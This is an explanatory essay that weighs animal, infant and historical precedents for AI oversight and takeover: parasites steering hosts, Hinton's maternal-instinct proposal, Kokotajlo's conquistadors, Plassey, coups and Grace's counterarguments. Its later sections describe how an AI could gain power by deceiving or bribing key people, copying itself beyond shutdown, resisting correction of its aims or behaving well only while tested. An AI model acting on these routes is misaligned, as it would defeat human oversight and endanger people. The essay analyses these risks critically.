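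The original finding still has support. *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour* (Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), which Webster co-authored, reports a test of 85 rats in which infected ones again spent more time in the cat zone. Among rats carrying genetically engineered parasites, that time rose with the amount of an enzyme that helps make dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. However, the ordinary parasite had the largest effect without any extra enzyme. The paper suggests that engineering weakened the other strains. Johnson and Koshy also cite three mouse studies in which deleting one of the parasite's two genes for this enzyme made no difference.

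Whether the change helps the parasite is even less certain. Tong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody knew whether cats eat infected rodents more often than healthy ones. The closest field evidence comes from *Toxoplasma gondii infections are associated with costly boldness toward felids* (Gering, Laubach and colleagues, 2021), which used three decades of observations of hyenas in Kenya. Infected cubs went closer to lions than uninfected cubs did, but the comparison included only 15 cubs, and 109 older hyenas showed no such difference. Among 11 hyenas that were tested as cubs and had a known cause of death, lions had killed all the infected animals and 17% of the others. But lions rarely eat the hyenas they kill, so even a real effect might do little for the parasite.

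### Ants, cockroaches and caterpillars

The benefit to the parasite is clearer with *Ophiocordyceps*, a group of fungi that infect ants. *The First of Us* describes how an infected ant communicates less with its nestmates, stops foraging, leaves the nest and climbs a plant. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) reports that infected ants in a Thai rainforest came down from their nests in the canopy and bit into veins on the undersides of leaves. The ant dies with its jaws locked, and the fungus grows out of its body and drops spores on ants below. Inside the nest, other ants would have cleaned the fungus away. In 2009, Sandra Andersen and colleagues moved dead ants to other parts of the forest and found that the fungus reproduced less well there.

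It is less clear how the fungus does this. Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks*, examined carpenter ants at the moment of the bite. They repeatedly photographed the tissue with an electron microscope and shaved off a thin slice, then trained a neural network to pick out the fungal cells. These cells had spread through the body and formed connected networks around the muscle fibres, but none were in the brain. According to a Penn State release, the team also infected other ants with *Beauveria*, a fungus that attacks many kinds of insect, to separate manipulation from the ordinary effects of infection.

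This suggests that the fungus acts on the muscles directly. But a fungus can secrete chemicals that reach the brain from outside, and David Hughes, one of the researchers, thought it might preserve the brain so that the ant lives long enough to bite. He said in *'Zombie ant' brains left intact by fungal parasite* (2017) that more research was needed to find out how much control the fungus has over the brain. *Multiomic interpretation of fungus-infected ant metabolomes during manipulated summit disease* (Will, Attardo and de Bekker, 2023) still described the mechanism as not fully understood.

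Biologists know much more about how the jewel wasp subdues the American cockroach, which is larger than the wasp. The wasp first stings the cockroach in the thorax, which weakens its front legs for a few minutes and gives the wasp time to aim a second sting into the head. Afterwards the cockroach can still stand, fly and turn itself over, but it rarely starts walking on its own. The wasp leads it by an antenna to a burrow, lays an egg on it and seals the entrance. The larva then eats the cockroach alive.

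In 2003 Gal Haspel, Lior Ann Rosenberg and Frederic Libersat made wasps' venom radioactive and traced it to the cockroach's brain and to a cluster of nerve cells just below it. Ram Gal and Libersat tested that cluster in 2010. Injecting it with either venom or a local anaesthetic made cockroaches walk less, even with no wasp involved. When the researchers removed the cluster beforehand, the wasp's sting lasted five times as long, as though the wasp were searching for it. These experiments are strong evidence about the mechanism, but the wasp also has a brain and isn't obviously less capable than the cockroach. The wasp doesn't always win, either. In 2018 Kenneth Catania filmed cockroaches driving wasps off by kicking them in the head.

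Baculoviruses, which infect caterpillars, are a far simpler kind of parasite. Caterpillars of the spongy moth (formerly the gypsy moth) normally hide during the day and feed at night. *Baculoviruses* describes how infected ones climb to the treetops and die there, and their bodies liquefy and drip virus onto the leaves below. In 2011 Kelli Hoover and colleagues traced the climbing to a single viral gene, egt. According to *Behavioural manipulation of insect hosts by Baculoviridae*, deleting the gene disrupted the climbing, and putting it back restored the climbing. The restoration makes it unlikely that the deletion had damaged the virus in some other way.

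The gene makes an enzyme that inactivates the hormone that triggers moulting. Hoover and colleagues suggested that this hormonal change also causes the climbing. *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour* proposes that in another species, the beet armyworm, the gene instead gives the caterpillar time to climb by delaying its death. According to *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori*, deleting the gene from two other baculoviruses had no effect on host behaviour. *The Baculovirus Uses a Captured Host Phosphatase to Induce Enhanced Locomotory Activity* reports that the virus appears to have acquired the gene from an ancestral insect host, which may be why the enzyme works so well on the caterpillar's hormones.

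### How far the parasites' control goes

Each of these parasites is very good at changing one behaviour, or a short fixed series of them, in one host species or a few related ones. *Toxoplasma* infects a much wider range of animals, but the supposed benefit to the parasite of changing its host's behaviour applies only to animals that cats eat. The fungus can make an ant leave its nest and bite a leaf, but it can't send the ant back for food or change the ant's behaviour if the leaf falls off.

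Parasites also evolved this influence over many generations, as variants that happened to push the host in a direction useful to the parasite left more offspring. No individual parasite had to work out how to do it. The variants that failed left few traces, so anyone who judges by the famous cases is drawing a lesson from successes alone. Webster's wild rats carried many other parasites, but *Toxoplasma* was the only one she could link to a reduced fear of new things.

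These cases show that an attacker with almost no general capability can redirect a far more complex target if it has access to the right place and its method fits that target. The attack itself takes very little computation because evolution has already produced the method. An AI system has not evolved alongside people, but it can learn what influences them from human writing, and some writers already describe certain chatbot personas as parasitic.

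The parasites give much less support to the idea that humans could oversee a more powerful AI. Each of the four needs its host for only one job, and the host usually dies. People using a superintelligence to run a hospital would need it to keep working, and would need to correct it when it went wrong.

### Have complex brains evolved defences?

Parasites seem to manipulate insects often but mammals rarely. To explain this, the evolutionary psychologist Marco Del Giudice proposes in *Invisible Designers* (2019) that parasites and hosts have been in an arms race for hundreds of millions of years, and that some of the complexity of animal brains is there to make them hard to hijack. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe Your Zoloft Stopped Working* discusses the paper at length.

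His example of an easy target is the gammarid, a small relative of shrimps that slows down when its level of the chemical messenger serotonin is high. Parasitic worms raise that level, and a predator eats the slowed animal along with the worms. Researchers can also slow gammarids by injecting serotonin. Rats are harder to manipulate. *Toxoplasma*'s effect on them seems to involve dopamine, but rats that receive dopamine alone avoid cats more, if anything. To use this system, a parasite would need to alter several signals together.

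Del Giudice lists several possible defences:

- **Redundant signals.** Several systems control each behaviour, so changing one of them has little effect.
- **Feedback.** If something raises the level of a chemical, the brain becomes less sensitive to it.
- **Timing.** Real glands can release hormones in pulses. Thousands of separate parasites can't easily coordinate a pulse.
- **Individual differences.** If the same chemical affects each animal differently, no single method works on all of them.
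- **Adjustment in advance.** If nearly every animal carries a parasite that raises serotonin, the species can evolve a lower starting level. It may then do badly without the parasite.
- **Toxic messengers.** Some of the brain's signalling chemicals also kill microbes, so a parasite that tried to make them would poison itself.

Several chemical messengers are known to kill microbes in the laboratory, and people build up tolerance to many drugs that act on the brain. But the idea that these features evolved as defences against manipulation is a conjecture. Slate Star Codex argues that tolerance needs no special explanation, because bodies keep almost everything in balance. It also notes that amphetamines reliably raise dopamine, which is odd if parasites have long been attacking the dopamine system.

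Del Giudice suggests that a large enough brain can "outcompute" a parasite, so the parasite could make the host ill but not steer it in any complicated way. He calls this argument "admittedly speculative". Cruder manipulation can still work on large brains. Rabies, for example, makes mammals aggressive and spreads through their bites.

If he is right, parasites are a poor precedent for people who hope to control a superintelligence, since manipulation gets harder as the gap between the two sides widens. However, his account combines two features of animal brains, their complexity and their descent from ancestors that survived attacks, and a machine may have the first without the second. Capability alone might not protect an AI system, which could still have a simple weakness that nothing has ever exploited. Nobody could count on finding such a weakness, and a capable system might find and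 fix it first.

### Why a cry moves a parent

Evolution shaped mothers to respond to their babies, so a baby doesn't have to get past its mother's defences. Parents who ignored their babies left fewer descendants, so the tendency to care spread. Marc Bornstein and colleagues (2017) observed 684 first-time mothers in 11 countries and found that they typically responded to crying by picking the baby up, holding it or talking to it. A baby can get this response without understanding its mother, and it has no other way to make her do anything.

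The shared interest has limits, which Robert Trivers worked out in 1974. Suppose that another month of breastfeeding gives a baby a benefit B, and that it costs the mother C in the survival of her future children. The mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours mothers who continue as long as

B > C.

The baby shares all its genes with itself but on average only half with a full brother or sister. Selection on the baby therefore counts the cost to siblings at half, and favours continuing as long as

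B > C / 2.

Early on, B might be 8 and C might be 2, and mother and baby both do best if feeding continues. Later, when B has fallen to 3 and C has risen to 4, the mother does better to stop, but the baby still does better if she continues. With C still at 4, they agree again only when B falls below 2. If the future siblings will have a different father, the baby shares only a quarter of its genes with them, and the conflict lasts until B falls below 1.

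Trivers observed that a young animal can't throw its mother to the ground and feed when it likes, so it has to rely on psychological tactics. Since the mother uses its cries to judge what it needs, the young animal can gain by exaggerating. Mothers that can tell a hungry cry from an exaggerated one therefore have an advantage. The young animal's influence weakens as its interests diverge from its mother's.

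Cuckoos exploit the same response, though they share no interests with the birds that feed them. A female common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and the cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' own eggs out. The warblers feed the chick even after it has grown much larger than they are. Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble (1998) studied how one cuckoo chick gets as much food as a whole brood. They put a single blackbird or song thrush chick of similar size in a warbler nest, and the warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo. A cuckoo chick calls so fast that it sounds like several hungry warblers, and when the researchers played recordings of these calls beside the nest, the warblers brought more food.

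The parents instinctively respond to a signal that usually means their own chicks are hungry, and the cuckoo chick gives the same signal. Some hosts have evolved a defence. Naomi Langmore and colleagues reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens, small Australian songbirds, abandoned about 40% of the nests in which a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick was the only nestling.

An infant's own parents may also abandon it. In eighteenth-century Europe, parents left thousands of babies a year at foundling homes, where most of them died. In the United States, the risk of homicide is higher on the first day of life than at any later time, according to Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figures for 2008 to 2017. Unrelated adults can be even more dangerous. In the 1970s the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy described how male langur monkeys that take over a group often kill its infants.

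These infants were as helpless as others and presumably cried as loudly, so the difference was in the adults or their circumstances. Experiments on mice show that changing an adult's brain can change how it treats pups, even when the pups do nothing differently. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. When Zheng Wu and colleagues (2014) activated a small group of nerve cells in the brains of such males, the males stopped attacking and groomed the pups instead. When they destroyed the same type of cell in females, the females cared for pups much less.

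### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton's proposal, based on his example of the mother and baby, first drew wide attention in August 2025 at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. He argued that people will not be able to keep a more intelligent system submissive, so developers should give it maternal instincts instead. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically.

At a later conference in Toronto, BetaKit reported, he said that AI systems should care about people more than about themselves, and that only systems with such instincts could protect people from rogue ones. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". Back at Ai4 in August 2026, he told Egan that developers might still manage it "because we're still in control". At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife that October, he addressed the objection that a superintelligence could rewrite its own code to remove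 the instinct. According to ABC Color, he answered that a mother may wish she could sleep through her baby's crying, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

Yann LeCun replied on LinkedIn in August 2025 that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what LeCun had advocated for years. LeCun wants to build systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. The most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, and he compared them to the instincts of animals. Although Hinton and LeCun disagree about domination, both proposals depend on what developers build in before the system becomes powerful. But in LeCun's proposal people give the orders, while Hinton said at Starmus that people should think of AI systems as mothers, not assistants.

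Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who heads the AI company World Labs, told CNN at the 2025 conference that the comparison was the wrong way to frame the problem. She said AI should preserve people's dignity and their ability to make their own choices. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but it has very little say in the rest of its life. It can't choose where the family lives, and crying won't stop her from having it vaccinated.

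Li's objection is about what people should want, but it also exposes a problem with Hinton's example. Although the baby can redirect its mother, she has lasting control over it. The example therefore shows that a stronger party can treat a weaker one well, not that the weaker one is in charge. People might reasonably accept that arrangement if the alternative were extinction, but they would be giving up control and relying on the stronger party's care.

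The idea has one advantage over most other proposals for oversight. A baby with a loving mother doesn't need to judge her decisions, so its safety doesn't depend on how much more she understands. The child who inherits a company still has to pick out the honest manager among strangers. If developers could reliably make AI systems care for people as a loving mother cares for her baby, the size of the capability gap might matter much less.

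However, evolution, rather than the baby, produced the mother's care, over millions of years in which infants whose parents lacked it often died. Developers would have to produce similar care in an AI system in far fewer attempts, and without the shared genes that made care benefit the mother's line. They might copy some of its effects by training, but the cuckoo shows the risk of training a system to respond to a signal of need instead of the need itself. An AI system that learned to stop people from complaining could do so by making them happy or by making it harder to complain.

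Hinton's answer about self-modification has a similar gap. A mother who cares about her baby would plausibly refuse to give up that care, and the same reasoning applies to any system that already has the right aim. But a system whose aim is slightly wrong would have the same reason to protect that aim from correction.

Developers would also have to find out whether a system had a mother's care or only imitated it. In the same Starmus talk, Hinton warned that AI systems might behave well only while being tested. He called this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner during emissions tests. The imitation could therefore look the same as real care for as long as people could still change the system.

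## Small forces against large states

A few groups of people have gained power over far larger societies within years, using plans they made themselves, whereas the influence of parasites and infants evolved over many generations. These human cases matter most for judging whether a weaker agent can successfully attack a stronger one, because an AI system that tried to take over would also start with few resources and face opponents who could respond.

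### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a June 2020 talk by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, criticizes the view that a party can take over the world only if it has more power than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo had heard this view from other people who study AI risk, and he called it simplistic. On this view, the party must either start with the resources of a country like China or the United States, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI system that started in one laboratory with very little money would therefore need godlike intelligence or technology to win.

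Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, offered three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century.

| Commander | His own force | Opponent | Local help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons in 1519; about 1,000 men by 1521 | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by 1521 | Took the capital, Tenochtitlan, in about two years |
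| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | The Inca Empire, which was much bigger | Some Inca generals, then puppet emperors | Soon captured the emperor, but Spanish control was complete only in 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 Europeans | States around the Indian Ocean, some with more cannons than he had | Allies from local conflicts | Held strategic ports by 1513, seven years after he helped plan the campaign |

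Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for some months. The Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan then rose against the Spaniards and killed many of them as they fled. Cortés took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, and returned the following year with a much larger army.

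Pizarro told the Inca emperor Atahualpa that he came in peace, then ambushed him and gave orders to the Incas through him. Afonso wanted only the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean and didn't try to conquer the empires behind them.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly with only somewhat better technology and strategy, even if it knows little about the region. The conquerors were also fighting one another at the time. He infers that an AI takeover might not require new physical technology. It could look like a conflict between two groups of people, one with AI advisers, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers. He warns that he isn't a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

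In his talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the attacker never has to fight everyone at once. Cortés landed with 500 men and two years later made his final assault with at least 80,000, a 160-fold increase. He then faced between 80,000 and 300,000 Aztec warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal in number. In terms of the contest function, his early wins had moved the ratio of resources in his favour, and an AI system's early wins would have to do the same.

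### Clive at Plassey

An attacker can also win over part of the other side before the battle starts. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company led about 3,000 men against some 50,000 under Siraj ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal. Clive had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's senior commanders, who wanted the throne. Mir Jafar and his fellow conspirators commanded most of the army and kept their men out of the fighting. Clive won within a day and lost about two dozen men.

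The Company put Mir Jafar on the throne and collected about £2.5 million, but it didn't yet govern Bengal. It replaced him in 1760, went to war with his successor, and gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes only in 1765.

The size of Siraj's army is therefore a poor measure of the force that Clive had to beat. An AI system that could bribe, deceive or persuade a few people in important positions might likewise face much less resistance than one would expect from the number of its opponents. But Mir Jafar could see what he would gain, and he could negotiate with Clive as one ambitious man with another. People would have more reason to doubt an AI system's promises than Mir Jafar had to doubt Clive's.

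### Technology, experience and allies

The conquistadors had steel swords, horses and guns, which their opponents in the Americas lacked. Kokotajlo thinks this advantage was necessary but modest. The guns took two minutes to reload, and many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Some of his readers think he underrates horses, since the Incas had to learn during the war how to stop a cavalry charge, a skill European infantry had taken centuries to develop.

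Kokotajlo tries to separate technology from skill by asking what would have happened if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment and left. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they knew the country much better. He guesses that the missing factor was experience. Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done to Moctezuma, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast, while Atahualpa had never dealt with people like the Spanish.

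The historian Matthew Restall gave this idea some support in 2003. He argued that the Spanish routinely took rulers hostage and recruited local allies by the time Cortés landed, so his success can be explained without unusual genius. Japan in the 1850s is a suggestive comparison. Its leaders also faced foreigners with much better weapons, but they knew what Britain had recently done to China, and they kept their independence while they modernised. Like Japan's leaders, people today have had plenty of warning, but they have never seen an AI takeover.

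Restall puts much more weight on local allies than the traditional story does. Mexico contained many peoples who were hostile to one another and looked for partners against the strongest local power. From the Tlaxcalans' point of view, Cortés had joined their war. Spanish rule also remained incomplete for a long time. At first the Spaniards governed through local nobles and kept the existing tribute system. The last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697.

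Kokotajlo accepts that allies were essential and puts them at 98% of Cortés's army. He still has to explain why the Spaniards ended up dominating an alliance in which they were such a small minority. He raises this question himself, noting that the Spaniards were divided too, so an ambitious local ruler might have played them off against each other. He credits their diplomatic skill in part but says it was "mostly other things", which he doesn't identify. This is a serious gap, because the Spaniards gained lasting control only by dominating their allies as well as their enemies.

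One likely reason is that ships kept bringing more Spaniards, and nobody in Mexico could attack Spain. An AI system would not automatically have a base that its opponents couldn't reach, because it would start out on computers that people own and can switch off. It would first have to copy itself somewhere safer or make people unwilling to switch it off.

### The dispute over disease

Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including Moctezuma's successor. The Spaniards suffered much less because many of them had already had it. In Peru, an epidemic that was probably smallpox arrived before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two of his other sons then fought a civil war, and one of them, Atahualpa, had just won it when Pizarro reached him.

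Several readers objected that Kokotajlo had understated the role of disease. Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI forecasting, developed this objection most fully. He argued that a society that loses 90% of its population is left with less than a tenth of its strength, because commanders die, nobody brings in the harvest, and survivors who don't know what causes the disease blame one another. Such a society may barely be able to organise a defence.

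Kokotajlo replied that even a tenfold loss of strength would change his conclusion only slightly. A small force could then conquer a region 1,000 times its size instead of 10,000, and only in a time of disruption, but he considered such times common. He also thought that about half the population had died by the time of the conquests and that later epidemics killed many more. The Black Death killed a similar share of Europeans, and he knew of no small band of outsiders that had taken over a European kingdom as a result.

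The order of events in Mexico partly supports him. Cortés had already captured Moctezuma and allied with the Tlaxcalans when the epidemic began, so disease can't explain how he got that far, though it could explain how he won the final siege. In Peru, the civil war that gave Pizarro his opening and many of his allies might not have happened without the epidemic.

Kokotajlo also replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Barnett objected that Afonso had mostly taken trading ports. Kokotajlo pointed out that one of them, Malacca, was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had. Malacca shows that a small force can take a rich city without an epidemic. But a port is much easier to hold from the sea than an inland empire, so the case doesn't settle whether Cortés or Pizarro could have won without disease.

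Both sides can also cite Africa. Europeans held forts on the African coast for centuries but conquered most of the interior only in the late nineteenth century. Africans had more resistance to European diseases than Native Americans did, which supports Barnett. But malaria killed Europeans until they had quinine, so the disease, rather than African armies, may have kept them out.

Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that his conclusions applied "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew it after reading three history books. The dispute affects which AI risks deserve attention. If Barnett is right, the conquests are mainly a warning about engineered pandemics, and we can learn much less from them about an AI system whose strategy is only somewhat better than people's.

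### Expeditions that failed

Starting with famous conquerors means selecting on the outcome. Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three such successes from one small corner of Europe, within a few decades, are unlikely to be luck. He also had never heard of Afonso when he began writing, but predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third case and looked for one. That is better than choosing all three in advance, but a search for successful conquerors still leaves out those who failed.

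When an audience member at his talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo said that perhaps six to 12 parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that there were no other empires there as large as the two that fell. But several expeditions failed because people fought back. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro in Peru, landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men, conquered nothing and died during the expedition. In 1553 the Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and they kept most of their land for another three centuries.

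Afonso also failed at times. In 1510 the defenders of Calicut, in India, drove off a Portuguese attack in which he was badly hurt, and in 1513 he failed to take Aden. Chinese fleets beat the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522.

The expeditions on this list differed too much in size and purpose to give a reliable success rate, but they suggest that success depended on having a central authority to seize. The Aztecs and Incas each had a single ruler whom people were used to obeying, and the Spaniards could take over that chain of command. The Mapuche had no emperor to capture, and the Maya had many separate rulers. An AI system that captured one government would similarly still face nearly 200 others, although many of them rely on the same few technology companies.

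A January 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong makes the widest recent use of such cases. It pairs each of 13 ways superintelligence could go wrong with historical precedents. The first group includes Cortés, Pizarro, the Norman knights, the Bolsheviks, the Manchu conquest of China, invasive species, the computer worm Stuxnet, and Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI five days after the board dismissed him in 2023.

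The essay collects cases in which the feared pattern occurred, so it can't show how often that happens. The cases also differ in who was weaker. Cortés began with far fewer resources than the Aztecs, while the European powers that divided up Africa had far more than the people they conquered. Some of the winners didn't hold power for long. A coalition removed Napoleon, and senators killed Caesar. Both men lost to less gifted opponents, although the essay treats their careers as signs of how hard it is to stop a very capable strategist.

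A catalogue like this is still useful for finding ways control can change hands. For example, a Ming general let the Manchus into China through a pass in 1644 because he wanted their help against rebels. A government in a crisis might hand power to an AI system for a similar reason. Estimating how likely that is would also require the cases in which a state called in a dangerous ally and later got rid of it.

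### Wars between unequal states

Political scientists have counted failures along with successes in two related kinds of contest. In the first, a weak state or rebel movement tries to outlast a stronger invader. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars from 1800 to 1998 that caused an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its commitments elsewhere, and counted a war as asymmetric if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's figure.

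This threshold is lower than it may seem. Before the halving, the stronger side needs ten times the power of the weaker one. But because the measure multiplies population by number of soldiers, a state qualifies with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent, a far smaller gap than Cortés faced when he landed.

The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars. Its share of victories rose from about 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to more than half after 1950. Arreguín-Toft attributes the results to strategy. A direct approach means trying to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one means trying to break the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do by avoiding battle and causing steady losses. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same kind of approach, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when the approaches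 differed.

These percentages don't prove that a weak state can double its chances by switching to guerrilla warfare. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a population that will feed and inform them. States that have both may be harder to defeat whatever strategy they use. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, a book developed from the article, Arreguín-Toft (2005) argued that the pattern doesn't depend on the type of government or the weapons involved, but the strategies were not assigned at random.

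His count also leaves out the few wars in which the two sides became much closer in strength, which is how Cortés won. In most of the wars he counted, the stronger side attacked, so the weaker side could win by making the invader give up and go home. North Vietnam defeated the United States in this sense, but it never governed the United States. Even this kind of victory depends on when the outcome is judged. The publisher's summary of the 2005 book lists Afghanistan as a war that the United States won within months, yet the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

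The explanations for these wars depend on features of human states, so the wars may be less encouraging than they seem for people who would have to resist a powerful AI system. In 1975 Andrew Mack argued that strong states lose small wars because their survival isn't at stake, so voters or rival politicians eventually force them to stop. Arreguín-Toft disputes parts of this theory but agrees that a long war creates such pressure. An AI system might not have voters who tire of a war or rivals who could replace it.

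Guerrillas also suffer heavy losses if the invader shows no restraint, because they have to leave their families and farms unprotected. During the South African War of 1899 to 1902, Boer commanders chose to fight on as guerrillas partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. The British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. People who resisted a misaligned AI system could not count on its restraint either.

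### Coups

In a coup, a small group takes over a state from within. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to remove its leader. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The definition excludes popular uprisings, foreign invasions, and plots that never went further than planning.

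Powell and Thyne have kept the data on coups up to date. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts since 1950. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 successes up to 2024, so plotters have won about half the time. That looks like a high success rate for a few people acting against a whole state.

However, plotters choose when to act. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* observes that nobody would stage a coup without some assurance of success. The 491 attempts took place over more than 12,000 country-years, or about one per country every 25 years. Most of the time, officers who might have wanted to seize power presumably expected to fail. In 2016 Quartz's *Coups d’etat have become less common but more successful* reported a trend that would fit with plotters becoming more selective, though it could have other explanations.

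The success rate also depends on whether failed plots are counted. When Powell and Thyne checked earlier lists of coups, they removed 167 events, mostly plots and rumours, in which nobody had openly challenged the leader. If all of these were real plots that failed, adding them would lower the success rate from 50% to about 37%. Some were probably invented, because governments can use a supposed plot to justify repression. Other plots never became public. The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, records thwarted conspiracies as a separate category, which makes this problem easier to study.

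Coup plotters are weak only in that they start with a small part of the state's resources. They already have offices, and often weapons and soldiers who obey them, but they still need others to go along. In 1962 Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, failed to seize power because he couldn't win enough support in the army. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argued in 2014 that most soldiers try to join whichever side they expect to win. This is why plotters rush to the radio station and announce that they have already won.

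If governments give AI systems important work inside the state, coups are a closer precedent for AI takeover than the conquistadors are. Such a system would need access to the channels through which officials and soldiers learn whom to obey, and enough people would have to believe its messages, but it wouldn't need to defeat an army. Half of all coup attempts succeeded, but an attempt counts as a success if the plotters held power for at least a week, so this rate is weak evidence about lasting control.

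### Does greater intelligence bring power?

The conquistadors and most coup plotters had no great advantage in general intelligence over their opponents. Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, doubts that a moderate advantage in general intelligence would bring an AI system much power. Kokotajlo wrote his article to refute a view that she and others held, and she commented on a draft. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean thanks to what billions of other people have discovered, built and organised.

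An AI system somewhat more intelligent than any person therefore could not match what whole societies do. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century, working on it. Grace concludes that nobody should expect someone slightly more brilliant than von Neumann to produce better weapons alone.

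Grace also points out that intelligence is only one of many advantages, along with money, allies and a reputation for honesty. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and that elephants don't rule gnats. These examples are weaker than her point about society, because few clever people are trying to take over anything and elephants would gain nothing by ruling gnats. The range of intelligence among people may also be small compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence, although Grace notes that in chess the range of ability among human players is very wide.

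Grace's argument fits the conquistadors quite well. Their swords, ships and methods came from European societies, and most of their soldiers came from American ones. They could use both because people treated them as men who could sign treaties, command troops and own land. AI systems may have none of these rights. Grace expects their earnings to go to their owners, and she thinks people will hesitate to rely on systems whose aims they can't check. People will also have AI tools of their own, which should narrow the gap between them and these systems.

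In Kokotajlo's scenario, an AI adviser can avoid some of these obstacles by using the money and legal rights of the people it advises. Grace allows that persuasive systems might talk people into giving them power. She also thinks AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with one another, the abilities she says made humans powerful.

Grace adds that the usual argument for AI catastrophe would apply equally well to corporations, which also pursue goals that differ from most people's. Yet few people expect corporations to destroy humanity. One reply is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes. Grace accepts that this might be a real difference, but says the argument should then state it. If the difference matters, a company that replaced most of its staff with AI systems would lose part of this safeguard.

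Grace thinks that whether AI systems could take over the world depends largely on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it serves their own aims. In her view, a total barely above what von Neumann could do would probably not be enough, but the equivalent of a million human civilisations probably would be. Between these extremes, the speed of growth matters, because a slow increase would give people years of practice in dealing with weaker systems that tried to gain power. But a single clever AI adviser may soon become many, because companies can run many copies of a model at once.

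## Institutions in which the weaker party gives the orders

Unlike Cortés and the coup plotters, who had to seize command, presidents, legislatures and company boards hold it from the start, even though the people they command are often better armed, better informed or more skilled. LeCun's example of a leader with clever advisers is a mild case of this. These arrangements are relevant to AI oversight only if an AI system would have similar reasons to obey, so those reasons matter more than the number of examples.

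### The principal-agent model

Economists study such arrangements with the principal-agent model, in which an agent (not necessarily an AI) does a task for a principal. Trouble arises when the two want different things and the agent knows something the principal doesn't. *Agency Theory*, an article on civilian control of armies, gives the example of a car owner who can't tell what is wrong with her car and relies on a mechanic who earns more from a bigger repair. She may choose a dishonest mechanic because all mechanics claim to be honest, which economists call adverse selection. The mechanic may also do unnecessary work because she can't check it, which they call moral hazard. The extra money he earns from her ignorance is an "agency rent".

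Suppose an unnecessary repair earns the mechanic £200, and he loses £1,000 of business if a customer finds out. If customers find out one time in four, cheating costs him £250 on average, and he does better to be honest. If they find out one time in ten, it costs him only £100, and he cheats. In general, an agent who cares only about his own gain will behave when

p × q × L > G,

where G is his gain from cheating, p is the chance that the principal notices, q is the chance that she then punishes him, and L is what the punishment costs him.

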